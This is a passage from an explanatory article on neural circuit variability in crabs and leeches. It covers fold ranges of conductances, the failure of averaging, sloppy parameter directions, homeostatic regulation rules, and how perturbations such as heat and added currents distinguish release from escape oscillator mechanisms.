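A fold range is the largest value divided by the smallest, so it depends only on the two most extreme cells and tends to grow with the size of the sample. If a conductance follows a bell curve across crabs, with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the mean, the largest value in a sample of 10 crabs will typically be a little under three times the smallest. In a sample of 50 it will be about five times, although the crabs are equally variable. A sixfold range doesn't mean that two crabs picked at random differ sixfold, and a ninefold range in one study and a sixfold range in another need not mean that one kind of neuron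 is more variable. A single bad measurement can also stretch the range. To guard against that, Tobin and colleagues discarded values at least 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, which removed eight of their 582 samples.

The time of collection matters too. The researchers collected one group of heart cells in August, and the other two in October and November of the following year. Average I_H mRNA was five times higher in the August group than in the November group. The researchers suggest that season might be responsible, through temperature or mating cycles, and mention unpublished measurements from spiny lobsters in which I_A and I_H were largest in spring and smallest in winter. Because each group's cells were processed together, differences in processing could also contribute. Comparing crabs from different months therefore mixes differences between individuals with differences between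 batches.

The heart cells resembled one another much more in the ranking of their channel genes than in the proportions. The sodium channel gene *para* was the most abundant of the eight genes in every cell in which the researchers measured it, and the potassium channel gene *shaw* was the least abundant in 84 per cent of cells. But the ratio of *para* to *shaw* ranged from 9 to 56.

### Can synapses make up for different neurons?

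Two crabs whose neurons differ could still produce the same rhythm if their synapses differ in a way that compensates. Testing this in living cells requires control over the strength of a synapse, which the dynamic clamp provides. *Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes a version in which a computer reads the voltages of two neurons that have no natural connection in the dish and continuously updates the currents of an artificial inhibitory synapse and an artificial I_H. The neurons then respond to each other as if the synapse were real.

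Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2009), in *Reliable neuromodulation from circuits with variable underlying structure*, built two-cell circuits in this way from gastric mill neurons, another type in the same ganglion. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010), in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*, measured six properties of each living neuron from four stomatogastric types and coupled each one to the same simulated neuron. Because the simulated neuron was always identical, any differences between circuits at the same settings had to come from the living cell.

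They found that a circuit's synapses can compensate for differences in its neurons' excitability. The rebound described earlier may explain how. A neuron that fires easily escapes from inhibition early, but a stronger inhibitory synapse can keep it silent for longer. A less excitable neuron needs a weaker synapse to fire at the same moment.

This is better evidence than a simulation because living neurons have all their currents, including any that modellers have left out. It shows that compensation can work in real cells when an experimenter adjusts the synapse. It does not show whether crabs adjust their own synapses to suit their neurons.

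### When the output differs too

The argument so far has treated the rhythm as the same in every animal. If the rhythms differ, we should expect the parameters to differ somewhat too, even if only one parameter set can produce each rhythm. Several-fold variation in conductances is therefore evidence of degeneracy only to the extent that the animals' rhythms are alike.

The medicinal leech is a good animal for measuring differences between individuals. It pumps blood through two heart tubes, one on each side of the body. One tube contracts in a wave from rear to front, while the segments of the other contract almost together, and the two sides swap patterns every one to six minutes. Interneurons in a central pattern generator inhibit the motor neurons, which excite the heart muscle segment by segment. An experimenter can record all three levels and, because the chain has no feedback within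 it, can follow variation from one level to the next.

Wenning and colleagues compiled recordings from 153 leeches and measured phase differences, the delays between bursts in two segments as a fraction of the cycle. In the rear-to-front pattern, the delay between two of the interneurons averaged about 0.23 of a cycle in the animals with recordings from both sides. The standard deviation of this delay was about 0.06 across the 129 leeches in which they recorded interneurons.

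The delay varied far less within each leech than between leeches. When one side returned to the same pattern a few minutes later, the delay typically differed from its earlier value by 0.02 to 0.03. Most of the spread between leeches therefore reflects differences that last at least as long as an experiment.

Some of these differences also occur within one animal. The interneurons on the left and right sides have the same genes and belong to the same circuit, but their delays typically differed by 0.06 of a cycle. To judge this difference, Wenning and colleagues randomly paired the left side of one leech with the right side of another 10,000 times. In the rear-to-front pattern, the two sides of a single leech were not significantly more alike than the mismatched sides in either the interneurons or the heart muscle. The two sides did match better than chance in the motor neurons, and in the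 synchronous pattern they did so at every level. Chance events in development may therefore cause part of the variation, though the researchers think genes and life history are likely to be important sources too.

The motor neurons' delay also varied less than the interneurons' delay, with a standard deviation of about 0.045. Wenning and colleagues suggest that a mechanism between the two levels limits the variation. But the motor neurons' delay is shorter, at about 0.13 of a cycle, so it varies no less relative to its size.

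### Which parameters make one leech differ from another?

Leeches differ in their output, in the timing of their interneurons and in the strength of their synapses. To find out which differences matter, Günay, Doloc-Mihu and colleagues (2019), in *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit*, modelled six leeches individually. For each leech they had the interneurons' spikes, the motor neurons' responses and the strengths of the synapses connecting them. To measure a synapse, experimenters had clamped the motor neuron's voltage and averaged the current that followed each spike of one interneuron, so that currents from the motor neuron's other inputs largely cancelled out. The data did not include the motor neurons' own membrane conductances.

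The model contains the motor neurons of segments 8 and 12 on both sides of the body. Günay and colleagues fed it the recorded interneuron spikes and required it to match 18 features of that leech's output. They started with one set of membrane conductances that earlier modellers had fitted to one of the six leeches.

With the measured average synaptic strengths, this model failed to reproduce a second leech that had a longer delay between segments. A search through some 12,000 combinations of membrane conductances, electrical coupling and overall synaptic scaling did not produce a match either. When the researchers kept the original membrane conductances for every leech and let the strength of each synapse vary within one standard deviation of its measured average, the model matched all six leeches.

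They also tried the reverse, keeping the new synaptic strengths and varying the membrane conductances. Between 1 and 13 per cent of the conductance sets worked, depending on the leech. Of the 122 sets that worked for one animal, between 28 and 85 per cent worked in each of the other five.

In this model, differences in membrane conductance are not needed to explain how the leeches differ, but the model still fits if conductances vary within limits. Many sets of membrane conductances fit a single leech, and some fit several. The results are consistent with the motor neurons of real leeches differing as much as those of crabs or hardly at all.

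The case for the synapses also has a weakness, because the fitted models needed a relation that the measurements did not show. Günay and colleagues computed an index of how strongly one interneuron favours segment 8 and another favours segment 12, a pattern that should lengthen the delay. From leech to leech, the index rose with the delay in the fitted models but stayed almost flat in the measured strengths, although each adjusted synapse was within its measurement error. They suspect small errors in the measured averages, which could make a model inaccurate if it depends on the relative strengths of its inputs. More precise measurements could confirm the relation or rule it out.

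The result need not conflict with the pyloric models described earlier, in which the rhythm survived changes to the synapses more often than changes to the membrane conductances. Those models only had to produce a pyloric rhythm, while Günay and colleagues required a match to one particular animal's timing. A synapse can vary without stopping the rhythm and still set an individual's timing.

### Several-fold differences, similar timing

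In the lobsters that Prinz and colleagues used to set their criterion, the phase at which LP starts has a standard deviation of about 5 per cent of a cycle, close to the 6 per cent for the leech interneurons. Wenning and colleagues warn that phase can vary even when it is independent of cycle length, as it is in these animals.

Both circuits' output varies between animals, but the order of firing stays the same and its timing varies by only a modest fraction of a cycle. The crab measurements show that single parameters differ considerably more between healthy animals, often by a factor of two or more, and the PD pairs make it very unlikely that these differences are mostly measurement error.

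These measurements provide less information about whole parameter sets, because the studies measured at most a handful of conductances in any one cell. Fold ranges for single channels can exaggerate how much of the solution set living animals occupy. If two conductances each vary sixfold, the animals fill a square on a graph of one against the other when the two vary independently, but only a line when their ratio is fixed, as in the two-current neuron. The correlated genes in the heart cells fall between these cases.

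## Finding the structure among the working parameter sets

Researchers who represent a group of animals by one model usually average the animals' conductances. Because a circuit's conductances can depend on one another, that average may fall outside the region of parameter values where the circuit works, depending on the region's shape.

### Why an average of working circuits can fail

Suppose a circuit has two conductances, g1 and g2, and works when g1 × g2 lies between 10.8 and 13.2. One animal has conductances of 2 and 6, and another has 6 and 2. Both products are 12, so both circuits work. Averaging them gives conductances of 4 and 4, and that circuit fails because the product is 16. Better measurements would not help, because the working combinations form a curved band, and the midpoint between two distant points on that band lies outside it.

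Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues (2002), in *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model*, found the same problem in a more realistic setting. They had measured three potassium conductances in one identifiable crab neuron across 22 preparations, and each varied about three- to fourfold. To see how averaging might affect such data, they built 2,000 model neurons, each with five randomly drawn maximal conductances. In 164 of the models, every burst contained exactly one spike. They treated these as if they were the same neuron recorded in 164 animals and averaged each conductance. A model built from the averages fired three spikes per burst.

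When an average model fails, modellers usually adjust its parameters within the measured spread. Golowasch and colleagues also tested this approach, drawing 500 more models from within one standard deviation of the mean and allowing for how the conductances varied together. Of these, 28 per cent fired one spike per burst, compared with 8 per cent of the original random models, but most were still the wrong kind of neuron.

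The cause lies in two of the five conductances. To fire a second spike, a neuron needs enough sodium current to start it and enough of a fast potassium current to bring the voltage back down after the first. A neuron short of either fires only once. On a graph of one conductance against the other, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm where sodium is low and another where potassium is low. Their average falls between the arms, where a neuron has enough of both currents to fire extra spikes.

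Each conductance, plotted alone, is low in most of the 164 neurons and shows no sign of two separate groups. The L-shaped relation appears only when a researcher knows both values for the same neuron. It is lost if sodium measurements come from one set of crabs and potassium measurements from another, which can easily happen when researchers can measure only a few conductances in each cell.

Averaging sometimes works. In the same set of models, the average of the two-spike neurons fired two spikes, and the same held for the neurons with more spikes. Golowasch and colleagues didn't know how often averaging fails in complex systems, but they suspected it fails more often than people think. A different kind of average, such as the geometric mean, can also help. In the invented example, the geometric mean of 2 and 6 is 3.46, and an animal with 3.46 for both conductances has a product of 12. This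 works because the band g1 × g2 ≈ 12 becomes straight when both axes are logarithmic. But you have to know the shape of the working region to choose the right average, and logarithms don't straighten every shape.

### Stiff and sloppy directions

Logarithms also make it easier to describe how much freedom the parameters have. Let x be the natural logarithm of g1/3.46, and y the natural logarithm of g2/3.46. A value of 0.1 for x then means that g1 is about 10 per cent above 3.46, and x + y measures how far the product is from 12. Suppose that the circuit's departure from its target behaviour has a cost

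C = 100(x + y)² + 0.01(x − y)²

and that the circuit works as long as C stays below 1. If x and y are equal, x + y can move by 0.1 in either direction, which keeps the product within about 10 per cent of 12, much as before. If x + y is zero, x − y can move by 10 in either direction. The tolerated range is 100 times wider along x − y than along x + y. Modellers call the narrow direction stiff and the wide one sloppy.

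With these numbers, the same conductance can look tightly constrained or almost free, depending on whether the other conductance can also change. Changing g1 alone by about 10 per cent makes the circuit fail. If g2 can change in the opposite direction, x can reach 5, which makes g1 nearly 150 times its reference value. Nowotny and colleagues found a milder version of this effect when they refitted their LP model.

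With many parameters, the stiff and sloppy directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. Its eigenvectors are the directions, and its eigenvalues measure how steeply the cost rises along each one. The tolerated width is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue. In the example, the eigenvalues are 400 and 0.04, a ratio of 10,000, so the tolerated width is 100 times larger along the sloppy direction than along the stiff one.

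Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007), in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models*, did this calculation for 17 published models of processes inside cells, including daily rhythms, metabolism and the cell cycle. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters. For each model, the researchers measured how much the molecules' time courses changed as the parameters moved away from their published values. In all but one model, the largest eigenvalue was more than a million times the smallest, so the sloppiest direction was generally over 1,000 times as wide as the stiffest.

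The eigenvalues were also spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the parameter combinations that matter and those that don't. This complicates the earlier count of free dimensions as N − M, which treats each direction as either free or fixed. In a sloppy model, the number of free dimensions depends on how much error the researcher accepts. The researchers also couldn't sort the parameters into important and unimportant ones, because most directions mixed several parameters.

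Sloppiness affects what a modeller should measure. If an experimenter measures g1 and g2 in the animal with conductances of 2 and 6, and both readings are 20 per cent too high, the resulting model has a product of 17.3 and fails, although neither error is large by the standards of the previous section. A modeller who instead adjusts g1 and g2 until the output is right will get the product right, but may get both conductances badly wrong. Gutenkunst and colleagues describe a real example, a model of growth-factor signalling with 48 parameters. When the model was fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments, the plausible range of every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50. The model still made usefully precise predictions about interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. The researchers concluded that modellers should focus on predictions rather than parameters.

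According to *Calibration of ionic and cellular cardiac electrophysiology models*, a review of heart-cell modelling, Apgar, Witmer, White and Tidor disagreed with that advice, arguing that sloppiness is a failure of identifiability, which different experiments can remedy. For example, if a new experiment depends on g1 alone and adds 100x² to the invented cost, the widest direction is only about 2.6 times as wide as the narrowest, and the data constrain both conductances fairly well.

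The remedy has limits, though. *Sloppiness*, a 2023 study of the concept, notes that experiments designed to estimate a sloppy model's parameters precisely may make its predictions less accurate. One plausible reason is that every model leaves things out, and the results of an unusual experiment may depend on them. The remedy also determines the parameters of only one crab, and g1 may still differ in another.

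None of the 17 models describes a neural circuit, so the general finding does not necessarily apply to the crab. Pyloric models are consistent with it, though, since the rhythm persisted along a long path between two distant parameter sets but broke down after a small step off that path.

### How a neuron could find a working set

A neuron replaces its ion channels throughout its life, so it needs some way to stay within the region of working parameter sets, which is very narrow in some directions. Many models assume homeostatic regulation, in which the neuron slowly adjusts its own conductances or synapses to hold its activity near a target. Modellers usually choose calcium as the signal of how active the neuron is. Calcium enters through channels that open when the voltage rises, so its average concentration inside the cell goes up with activity.

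O'Leary, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules*, simulated neurons in which a readout of activity controls how fast the cell makes each type of channel. The conductances became correlated, and the correlations depended on the relative rates of expression. A stripped-down rule shows why. Let each conductance change according to

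dg_i/dt = k_i × (T − Ca)

where Ca is the average calcium concentration, T is its target, and k_i is the expression rate of channel type i. When calcium is below target, the cell adds channels of every type. When it is above target, the cell removes them. Because the term in brackets is the same for every channel type, the change in g1 is always k1/k2 times the change in g2. If both start near zero, g1/g2 stays at k1/k2 for as long as the rule operates.

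In the invented circuit, the rule reaches the same calcium target with different conductances, depending on the rates. Suppose calcium rises with the product g1 × g2 and reaches its target when the product is 12. If k1 is a third of k2, the conductances grow along a straight line and stop at g1 = 2 and g2 = 6. If k1 is three times k2, they stop at g1 = 6 and g2 = 2.

The rule can also explain why cells of one type may have different conductances in similar proportions. Suppose several neurons share the 1:3 rates but differ in some property the rule does not control, so calcium reaches its target when the product of the two conductances is 12 in one neuron, 27 in another and 48 in a third. They end at (2, 6), (3, 9) and (4, 12), so each conductance varies up to twofold while the ratio stays fixed. If the neurons also start with different numbers of channels, they keep part of that initial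 difference and scatter around the line. This looks like the pattern in crab heart cells, where channel gene expression is correlated but the ratios vary.

In *Cell Types, Network Homeostasis, and Pathological Compensation* (2014), O'Leary, Williams and colleagues derived a rule of this kind from generic assumptions about how cells make channels. In their model, different sets of expression rates produced different types of neuron. When the rule also controlled synapses, separate neurons, each regulating only itself, assembled into a working central pattern generator. The neuron compensated for the loss of some channel types, but when others were lost, the regulation itself destroyed the neuron's normal function.

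A fixed ratio between conductances is also useful during growth. Neurons in crustacean pattern generators grow several-fold between the juvenile and the adult while their firing stays similar. A neuron whose membrane doubles in area must roughly double every conductance to keep the same density of channels. *Activity-dependent compensation of cell size is vulnerable to targeted deletion* (Gorur-Shandilya, Marder and O'Leary, 2020) showed that feedback from average calcium influx can achieve this by adjusting many conductances together, without any direct measure of the cell's size. Deleting particular ion channels can defeat this compensation.

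### Does function alone explain the correlations?

A simpler explanation for correlations between channels is that neurons with other proportions may not work, so researchers never see them in healthy animals. Hudson and Prinz (2010), in *Conductance Ratios and Cellular Identity*, studied this possibility using the database of model neurons that had supplied the cells for the 2004 pyloric circuits. The database varies each of eight conductances independently over six values, so any correlation among neurons with the same activity must come from the requirements of that activity.

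They sorted the neurons by how they fired, for example into silent, spiking and bursting cells, and then the bursting cells by duty cycle. Within each group, they looked for pairs of conductances that rose or fell together. Each type of activity had its own combination of correlated pairs, as each type of stomatogastric neuron does. But 32 per cent of the correlations were negative, whereas experimenters had at the time reported only positive correlations in healthy identified neurons.

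A rule that raises and lowers all channels together would produce only positive correlations, which gives it some advantage over function alone. The advantage is not large, because 80 per cent of the correlations in the database involved a calcium conductance, which is hard to measure, so experimenters may have missed the negative ones. Hudson and Prinz predicted that experimenters would find negative correlations. A rule in which low activity adds some channels and removes others could also produce them.

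Hudson and Prinz also used the database to test whether correlations help a neuron keep its identity. They selected every model neuron whose conductances fitted a given correlation, whatever its activity, and found that a larger share fired in the expected way than in the database as a whole. The benefit was less clear when several features of the activity defined the cell type. They point out that a detailed LP model matched to nine measured features had shown no strong linear correlations. Fixing the ratio between two channels' conductances may help keep a neuron bursting, but is unlikely to be enough to make it an LP neuron.

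Some evidence also suggests that activity is not always the signal. The living neurons given extra I_A channels increased their I_H even though their electrical activity did not change, but extra I_H channels did not increase I_A. A link between the two channels' genes or proteins would explain this more directly than calcium would, and Hudson and Prinz list several possible links.

### What happens when a neuron falls silent?

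If activity keeps the conductances in proportion, a neuron that is silent for weeks should lose those proportions. The crab's lateral gastric (LG) neuron, which helps to move the teeth in its stomach, can be silent that long because it bursts only when there is food. *Distinct Strategies Regulate Correlated Ion Channel mRNAs and Ionic Currents* (Viteri, Temporal and Schulz, 2024) compares it with the PD neuron, which is never silent for long.

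They took LG neurons from crabs that had not eaten for at least three days. They left some silent and kept others active for eight hours by stimulating nerves that start the chewing rhythm. In each neuron, they measured three potassium currents by voltage clamp, then collected the cell and counted the mRNA for the corresponding channels. Most earlier studies did not have both measurements from the same cell.

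In PD neurons, the currents were correlated with one another, and so were the mRNAs. PD neurons with more *shal* mRNA also had a larger I_A. In LG neurons, the currents were correlated while the cell was silent, and the mRNAs were correlated after it had been active. The researchers found no relation between mRNA and current in LG neurons.

Viteri and colleagues propose that a bout of activity sets the proportions of mRNA in LG, and that the cell later uses this mRNA to build the currents it needs for its next bout. This would let activity regulate a neuron that is mostly silent. It remains an inference, because nobody could follow one LG neuron from activity to silence and back. The result also weakens the case for using mRNA as a substitute for conductance, since *shal* mRNA would be a fair guide to I_A in PD but a poor one in LG.

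### Can single neurons restore a circuit's rhythm?

It is harder to explain how regulation within each neuron could restore the rhythm of a whole circuit. Cutting the nerves that bring input to the stomatogastric ganglion stops the pyloric rhythm, which then returns over several days with the neurons firing in the right order. Yet LP could have the same average activity whether it fired before or after PY, so a rule that depends only on each neuron's average activity cannot specify the order.

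Stolting and Beer (2026), in *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, explored this with a recurrent neural network, in which artificial units feed back on one another. The network has only three units, for PD, LP and PY, and 15 parameters. An evolutionary search produced 100 versions with the correct firing order and timing close to a lobster's. Across these versions, seven parameters varied over more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

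The researchers then added a rule that adjusts the biases of two units, LP and PD. A unit's bias sets how readily it becomes active. The rule raises the bias when the unit's average output is below its target and lowers it when the output is above. To test recovery, they moved both biases away from their working values and let the rule run.

The rule stops changing the circuit once both averages match their targets, regardless of firing order. It therefore restores the rhythm reliably when, among all the circuits it can reach, only pyloric ones have those two averages. Suitable targets existed for 80 of the 100 circuits. For 14 others, every pair of averages found in a pyloric circuit also occurred in a faulty one, so recovery depended on where the disturbance had left the biases. In one circuit, a higher LP bias lowered LP's activity, and the rule drove the circuit away from the pyloric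 rhythm. The general prediction also had a few exceptions, such as when the biases cycled endlessly without reaching the targets.

When the rule controlled all three biases, it could restore the rhythm perfectly in all but one of the 100 circuits. Controlling a third bias brought more faulty circuits within the rule's reach, but this was outweighed by the benefit of a third average, which gave the rule another way to distinguish good circuits from bad.

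A species would presumably benefit from one rule that suits animals with different parameters. Of the 3,160 pairs among the 80 circuits, 96.7 per cent shared at least one successful rule. In a second set of circuits that had to match only the order of firing, the figure was 69.2 per cent. These percentages are encouraging, but they cover only pairs, and a rule that works for two circuits may not work for a whole population. The model also has no spikes, separate ion channels or noise, and noise could blur the difference between a good average and a bad one.

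Stolting and Beer conclude that some parameter sets may produce a good rhythm but be difficult to maintain, and that these sets may never occur in living crabs. This matters to the dispute over the 2004 database because the animals would then occupy less of the solution set than a search of the model suggests, even if each animal is free to settle at its own values.

### Is the rule the mechanism to look for?

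If crabs share a rule and not a set of conductances, one could call the rule the real mechanism. It is more compact, since a few targets and rates replace dozens of conductances that differ from crab to crab. It also explains facts that a list of conductances does not, including the correlations and the rhythm's recovery after a disturbance.

However, the rule may be as hard to identify as the conductances. In the simplified version, the slope of a correlation reveals k1/k2 but not k1 or k2, because doubling both rates brings the cell to the same conductances in half the time. Similarly, when Stolting and Beer halved the speed of a sample of their rules and doubled the simulated time, every rule performed as it had before. In *Correlations in ion channel expression emerge from homeostatic tuning rules*, regulation was also insensitive to the details of how activity controls each conductance,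 and it still worked when some channels responded in the wrong direction. Many rules could therefore produce much the same conductances.

The rule explains how a crab acquires and keeps conductances that work, so it is better thought of as the mechanism of the rhythm's stability than of the rhythm itself. It does not explain why LP fires before PY. That order depends on inhibition and rebound in the current circuit. Two crabs with the same rule may also respond differently to a drug, and predicting the difference requires knowing their conductances.

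Researchers can learn more about the structure among working parameter sets by watching a circuit recover than by comparing healthy circuits. After a pyloric circuit loses its inputs, its rhythm often appears and disappears in bouts before returning for good. Stolting and Beer suggest that the circuit crosses a region of working parameter sets during a bout but moves on because its average activity is still off target. If so, the neurons' average activity during the bouts should differ from their average after recovery. If the averages were the same, a rule based on average activity alone would not explain why the early bouts ended.

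## Perturbing circuits to tell their mechanisms apart

Recovery from a cut nerve is informative because the disturbance reveals differences that are not visible in a healthy rhythm. Researchers can learn more by choosing a disturbance to distinguish particular mechanisms. A perturbation is any change that an experimenter makes to a system to see how its behaviour responds, such as heat, a drug, a lesion or an added current. To test rival mechanisms, the researcher predicts how the system would respond under each one, picks a perturbation for which the predictions differ by more than the measurement error, applies it and compares the observed response with the predictions.

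The neuron with only potassium and sodium channels shows why the choice of perturbation matters. A small injected current distinguishes the version with potassium and sodium conductances of 9 and 1 nanosiemens from the version with 18 and 2. A drug that blocks half of the potassium channels does not. It lowers the potassium conductance from 9 to 4.5 in one neuron and from 18 to 9 in the other, and both neurons move from −67 to −56 millivolts, although one has twice as many channels of each type. The algebra guarantees this match, so observing it is no evidence that the neurons are alike.

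### Release and escape

Two neurons that inhibit each other can fire in alternation, forming a half-centre oscillator. Theorists have described two mechanisms for the switch from one cell to the other. Both depend on the synaptic threshold, the voltage above which a neuron inhibits its partner.

In the release mechanism, the active cell's voltage sags during its burst until it drops below the threshold. The cell then stops inhibiting its partner, which can fire. In the escape mechanism, I_H builds up in the inhibited cell until that cell's voltage rises above the threshold. The cell then inhibits its partner, ending the partner's burst. A threshold near the top of the slow voltage swing favours release, because the active cell's voltage has to sag only a little to cross it, while a threshold near the bottom favours escape.

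*Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* (Morozova, Newstein and Marder, 2022) compared the two mechanisms in living cells. The experimenters blocked the natural inputs to pairs of crab gastric mill neurons, which silenced the neurons. They then used the dynamic clamp to couple each pair and add an artificial I_H to each cell. This let them set the threshold, and hence the mechanism, while the cells kept all their own channels.

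The same threshold does not always give the same mechanism, since neurons differ from crab to crab. Morozova and colleagues therefore defined an escape to release quotient,

ERQ = (V_M − V_th) / V_M

where V_M is the average voltage of the two cells and V_th is the threshold. If V_M is −45 millivolts, a threshold of −50 gives −0.11 and a threshold of −38 gives 0.16. In 16 circuits, the experimenters raised the threshold from −54 to −28 millivolts in small steps, and the quotient followed an S-shaped curve. From the bends in the curve, they classed circuits below −0.038 as escape and those above 0.105 as release. Circuits in between use a mixture of the two.

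For many combinations of synaptic strength and I_H, escape and release circuits did not differ significantly in frequency, the size of the voltage swing, or the number and rate of spikes in a burst. The experimenters conclude that it is practically impossible to identify the mechanism from the spikes of an undisturbed circuit. That is slightly too strong for their own data, because the duty cycle, the share of each cycle filled by a burst, was about 20 per cent in escape and 42 per cent in release, with a spread of about 4 points in each group. But this difference helps only someone who already has both versions to compare, which a researcher who measures a duty cycle of 30 per cent in an unfamiliar circuit does not.

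The responses to perturbation differed much more:

| Change | Escape circuits | Release circuits |
|---|---|---|
| More I_H | Faster rhythm | Slower rhythm |
| Stronger inhibition | Slower rhythm | Slower rhythm |
| Heat, with the artificial currents held constant | Rhythm persists at a steady frequency | 9 of 15 circuits lose the rhythm |
| Heat that also doubles the artificial conductances | Rhythm persists at a steady frequency | Rhythm persists but slows |
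| Heat that also doubles the artificial conductances and their activation rates | Rhythm persists but speeds up greatly | Rhythm persists at a steady frequency |
| Added modulatory current | Frequency unchanged | Slower rhythm with larger voltage swings |

Adding I_H comes close to an ideal test because it should raise the frequency in escape, by helping the inhibited cell reach threshold sooner, and lower it in release, by keeping the active cell going for longer. At an intermediate threshold of −40 millivolts, where the mechanisms mix, the frequency did not depend on I_H. Strengthening the inhibition slowed both kinds of circuit, so it would not have told them apart.

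Escape circuits also needed more precise tuning than release circuits. The experimenters varied synaptic strength and I_H from 150 to 1,050 nanosiemens in ten circuits of each kind. Release circuits alternated over much of this range, but escape circuits did so only when the two conductances rose together. Otherwise, escape circuits typically fell silent or became lopsided.

### Why the effect of heat depends on the set-up

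Morozova and colleagues warmed the circuits from 10 to 20 °C, a range this species encounters in the wild. They first kept the artificial synapses and I_H the same at every temperature, so that any change came from the cells' own currents. Heat lowered the neurons' average resting voltage from −59 to −64 millivolts and shrank their spikes by about a third. In a release circuit, the threshold is so high that inhibition depends on spikes, so smaller spikes inhibit the partner less. The partner's voltage then falls less, which switches on less I_H, and the alternation can fail. Escape circuits depend much less on spikes, and their rhythm held steady as long as the two neurons were similar. When one was much less excitable than the other, it often could not escape at high temperature, and the rhythm stopped.

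Real synapses and I_H change with temperature, and conductances in these neurons typically about double over 10 °C. When the experimenters doubled the artificial conductances, the release circuits' voltage swings grew and their rhythm survived. When they also doubled the rates at which the currents switch on, both kinds of circuit kept oscillating. The paper's abstract describes release circuits as fragile to heat and escape circuits as resilient, but that contrast comes from the condition in which the artificial currents did not change with temperature, which is the least like an intact crab.

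In the more realistic condition, heat still distinguished the mechanisms because it affected their frequencies differently. Escape circuits sped up because I_H, which causes the rebound, built up faster. In release circuits, the effects of the faster rates and the larger conductances cancelled out. An experimenter who recorded only whether the rhythm survived would have missed the difference.

In comments published with the study, eLife's reviewers complained that it often mentioned robustness without defining it precisely. The published version distinguishes between a circuit that stays in the same state when perturbed and one in which a particular feature, such as frequency, shifts little. In the fully temperature-dependent condition, release circuits were robust in both senses, while escape circuits were robust only in the first.

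The last perturbation was I_MI, an inward current that several of the crab's transmitters and peptides switch on. When the experimenters added it to both cells of eight circuits, the average frequency in release fell from 0.29 to 0.22 cycles per second, and spikes per burst nearly doubled. The escape frequency stayed at 0.24. In mixed circuits the current made the rhythm less regular, especially when the two neurons already differed. Heat had stopped some release circuits, and I_MI restored alternation in all four that the experimenters treated. A circuit's tolerance of heat can therefore depend on which modulators are present.

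### Two versions of the chewing rhythm

In those experiments the researchers knew the mechanism because they had set it. The crab also has two natural circuits that produce similar rhythms by different means. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* reports a period of 6 to 10 seconds for the gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth in the crab's stomach, and about one second for the pyloric rhythm. The core of most well-studied versions of the gastric mill rhythm is a half-centre oscillator. *Feeding state-specific hormonal tuning of neural circuit modulation* describes how the LG neuron and an interneuron called Int1 inhibit each other and burst in alternation.

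An experimenter can start the rhythm by stimulating MCN1, a neuron outside the ganglion that projects into it, or by bathing the ganglion in the peptide CabPK. The two methods produce similar patterns but use different cellular and synaptic mechanisms. Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) tested whether the two circuits also respond alike to the same influences.

One influence was CCAP, a hormone that activates I_MI. It slowed the MCN1-driven rhythm and sped up the CabPK-driven rhythm, although it acted on the same current in the same neuron. The other was GPR, a sensory neuron that affected both rhythms in much the same way, although it acted through different synapses in each. If Powell and colleagues had tested only GPR, they could easily have concluded that the two circuits were the same.

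Morozova and colleagues propose that the MCN1 rhythm works by release and the CabPK rhythm by escape. Their results support this only in part. Adding I_MI slowed their release circuits, as CCAP slows the MCN1 rhythm. But it did not change the frequency of their escape circuits, whereas CCAP speeds up the CabPK rhythm. This mismatch may arise because they added I_MI to both neurons, while CCAP activates it in one neuron of the natural circuit.

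They also cite evidence from heat. Warming by 3 °C abolishes the MCN1 rhythm, but a version that depends on a different sensory pathway persists from 7 to 25 °C. That version is not the CabPK rhythm, so its heat tolerance does not directly test the proposal. *Neuromodulation Enables Temperature Robustness and Coupling Between Fast and Slow Oscillator Circuits* adds a complication. Heat can affect both the chewing circuit and the pathways that activate it, and the two effects are hard to distinguish. Experimenters can warm the circuit and the neurons that drive it separately, so a difference in heat tolerance may reflect which parts were warm.

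### What a matching response is worth

The GPR result suggests how to interpret null results, meaning tests that reveal no difference. Matching responses are evidence for a shared mechanism only to the extent that different mechanisms would have produced visibly different responses in the same test.

Suppose a researcher considers release and escape equally likely in an unfamiliar circuit with well-matched neurons, then finds that it keeps its rhythm at 20 °C. In the heat experiments, when the artificial currents did not vary with temperature, 6 of 15 release circuits kept their rhythm at 20 °C, as did essentially all escape circuits with well-matched neurons. The odds in favour of escape therefore rise from 1:1 to roughly 15:6, a probability of about 71 per cent. When the currents responded fully to temperature, both kinds of circuit kept their rhythm, so the same observation would leave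 the probability at 50 per cent.

The best way to apply the rule is to run the test on circuits known to differ. CCAP distinguishes the two chewing circuits and GPR does not. If a third version of the rhythm responded to CCAP as the MCN1 rhythm does, the match would favour a shared mechanism, though two circuits are a small sample for judging the test. Where this check isn't possible, a researcher can simulate the candidate mechanisms and see whether they predict different responses. Without either, a null result is little evidence that the mechanism is the same.

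Two circuits can respond differently to the same perturbation because their parameters differ, even if their mechanism at the level of dynamics is the same. Of the 15 release circuits, nine failed in the heat and six did not. Morozova and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how the individual neurons respond to temperature.

### Crashes at extreme temperature and pH

The pyloric rhythm persists across a wide range of ordinary conditions, and circuits with different conductances mostly respond alike within that range. Powell and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that under extreme perturbations these differences in conductance produce diverse patterns of disrupted activity. Experimenters call the loss of the rhythm a crash.

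Crashes are hard to compare because the usual measurements, such as phase and duty cycle, assume a regular rhythm and are undefined for a neuron that fires at random. Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, compiled recordings of the LP and PD neurons from 426 crabs, some from preparations exposed to changes in temperature or pH or cut off from their modulatory inputs. They divided the recordings into 94,844 segments of 20 seconds and described each by the intervals between its spikes and the relative timing of the two cell types. An algorithm then placed segments with similar descriptions close together on a two-dimensional map, and the researchers labelled its regions by hand.

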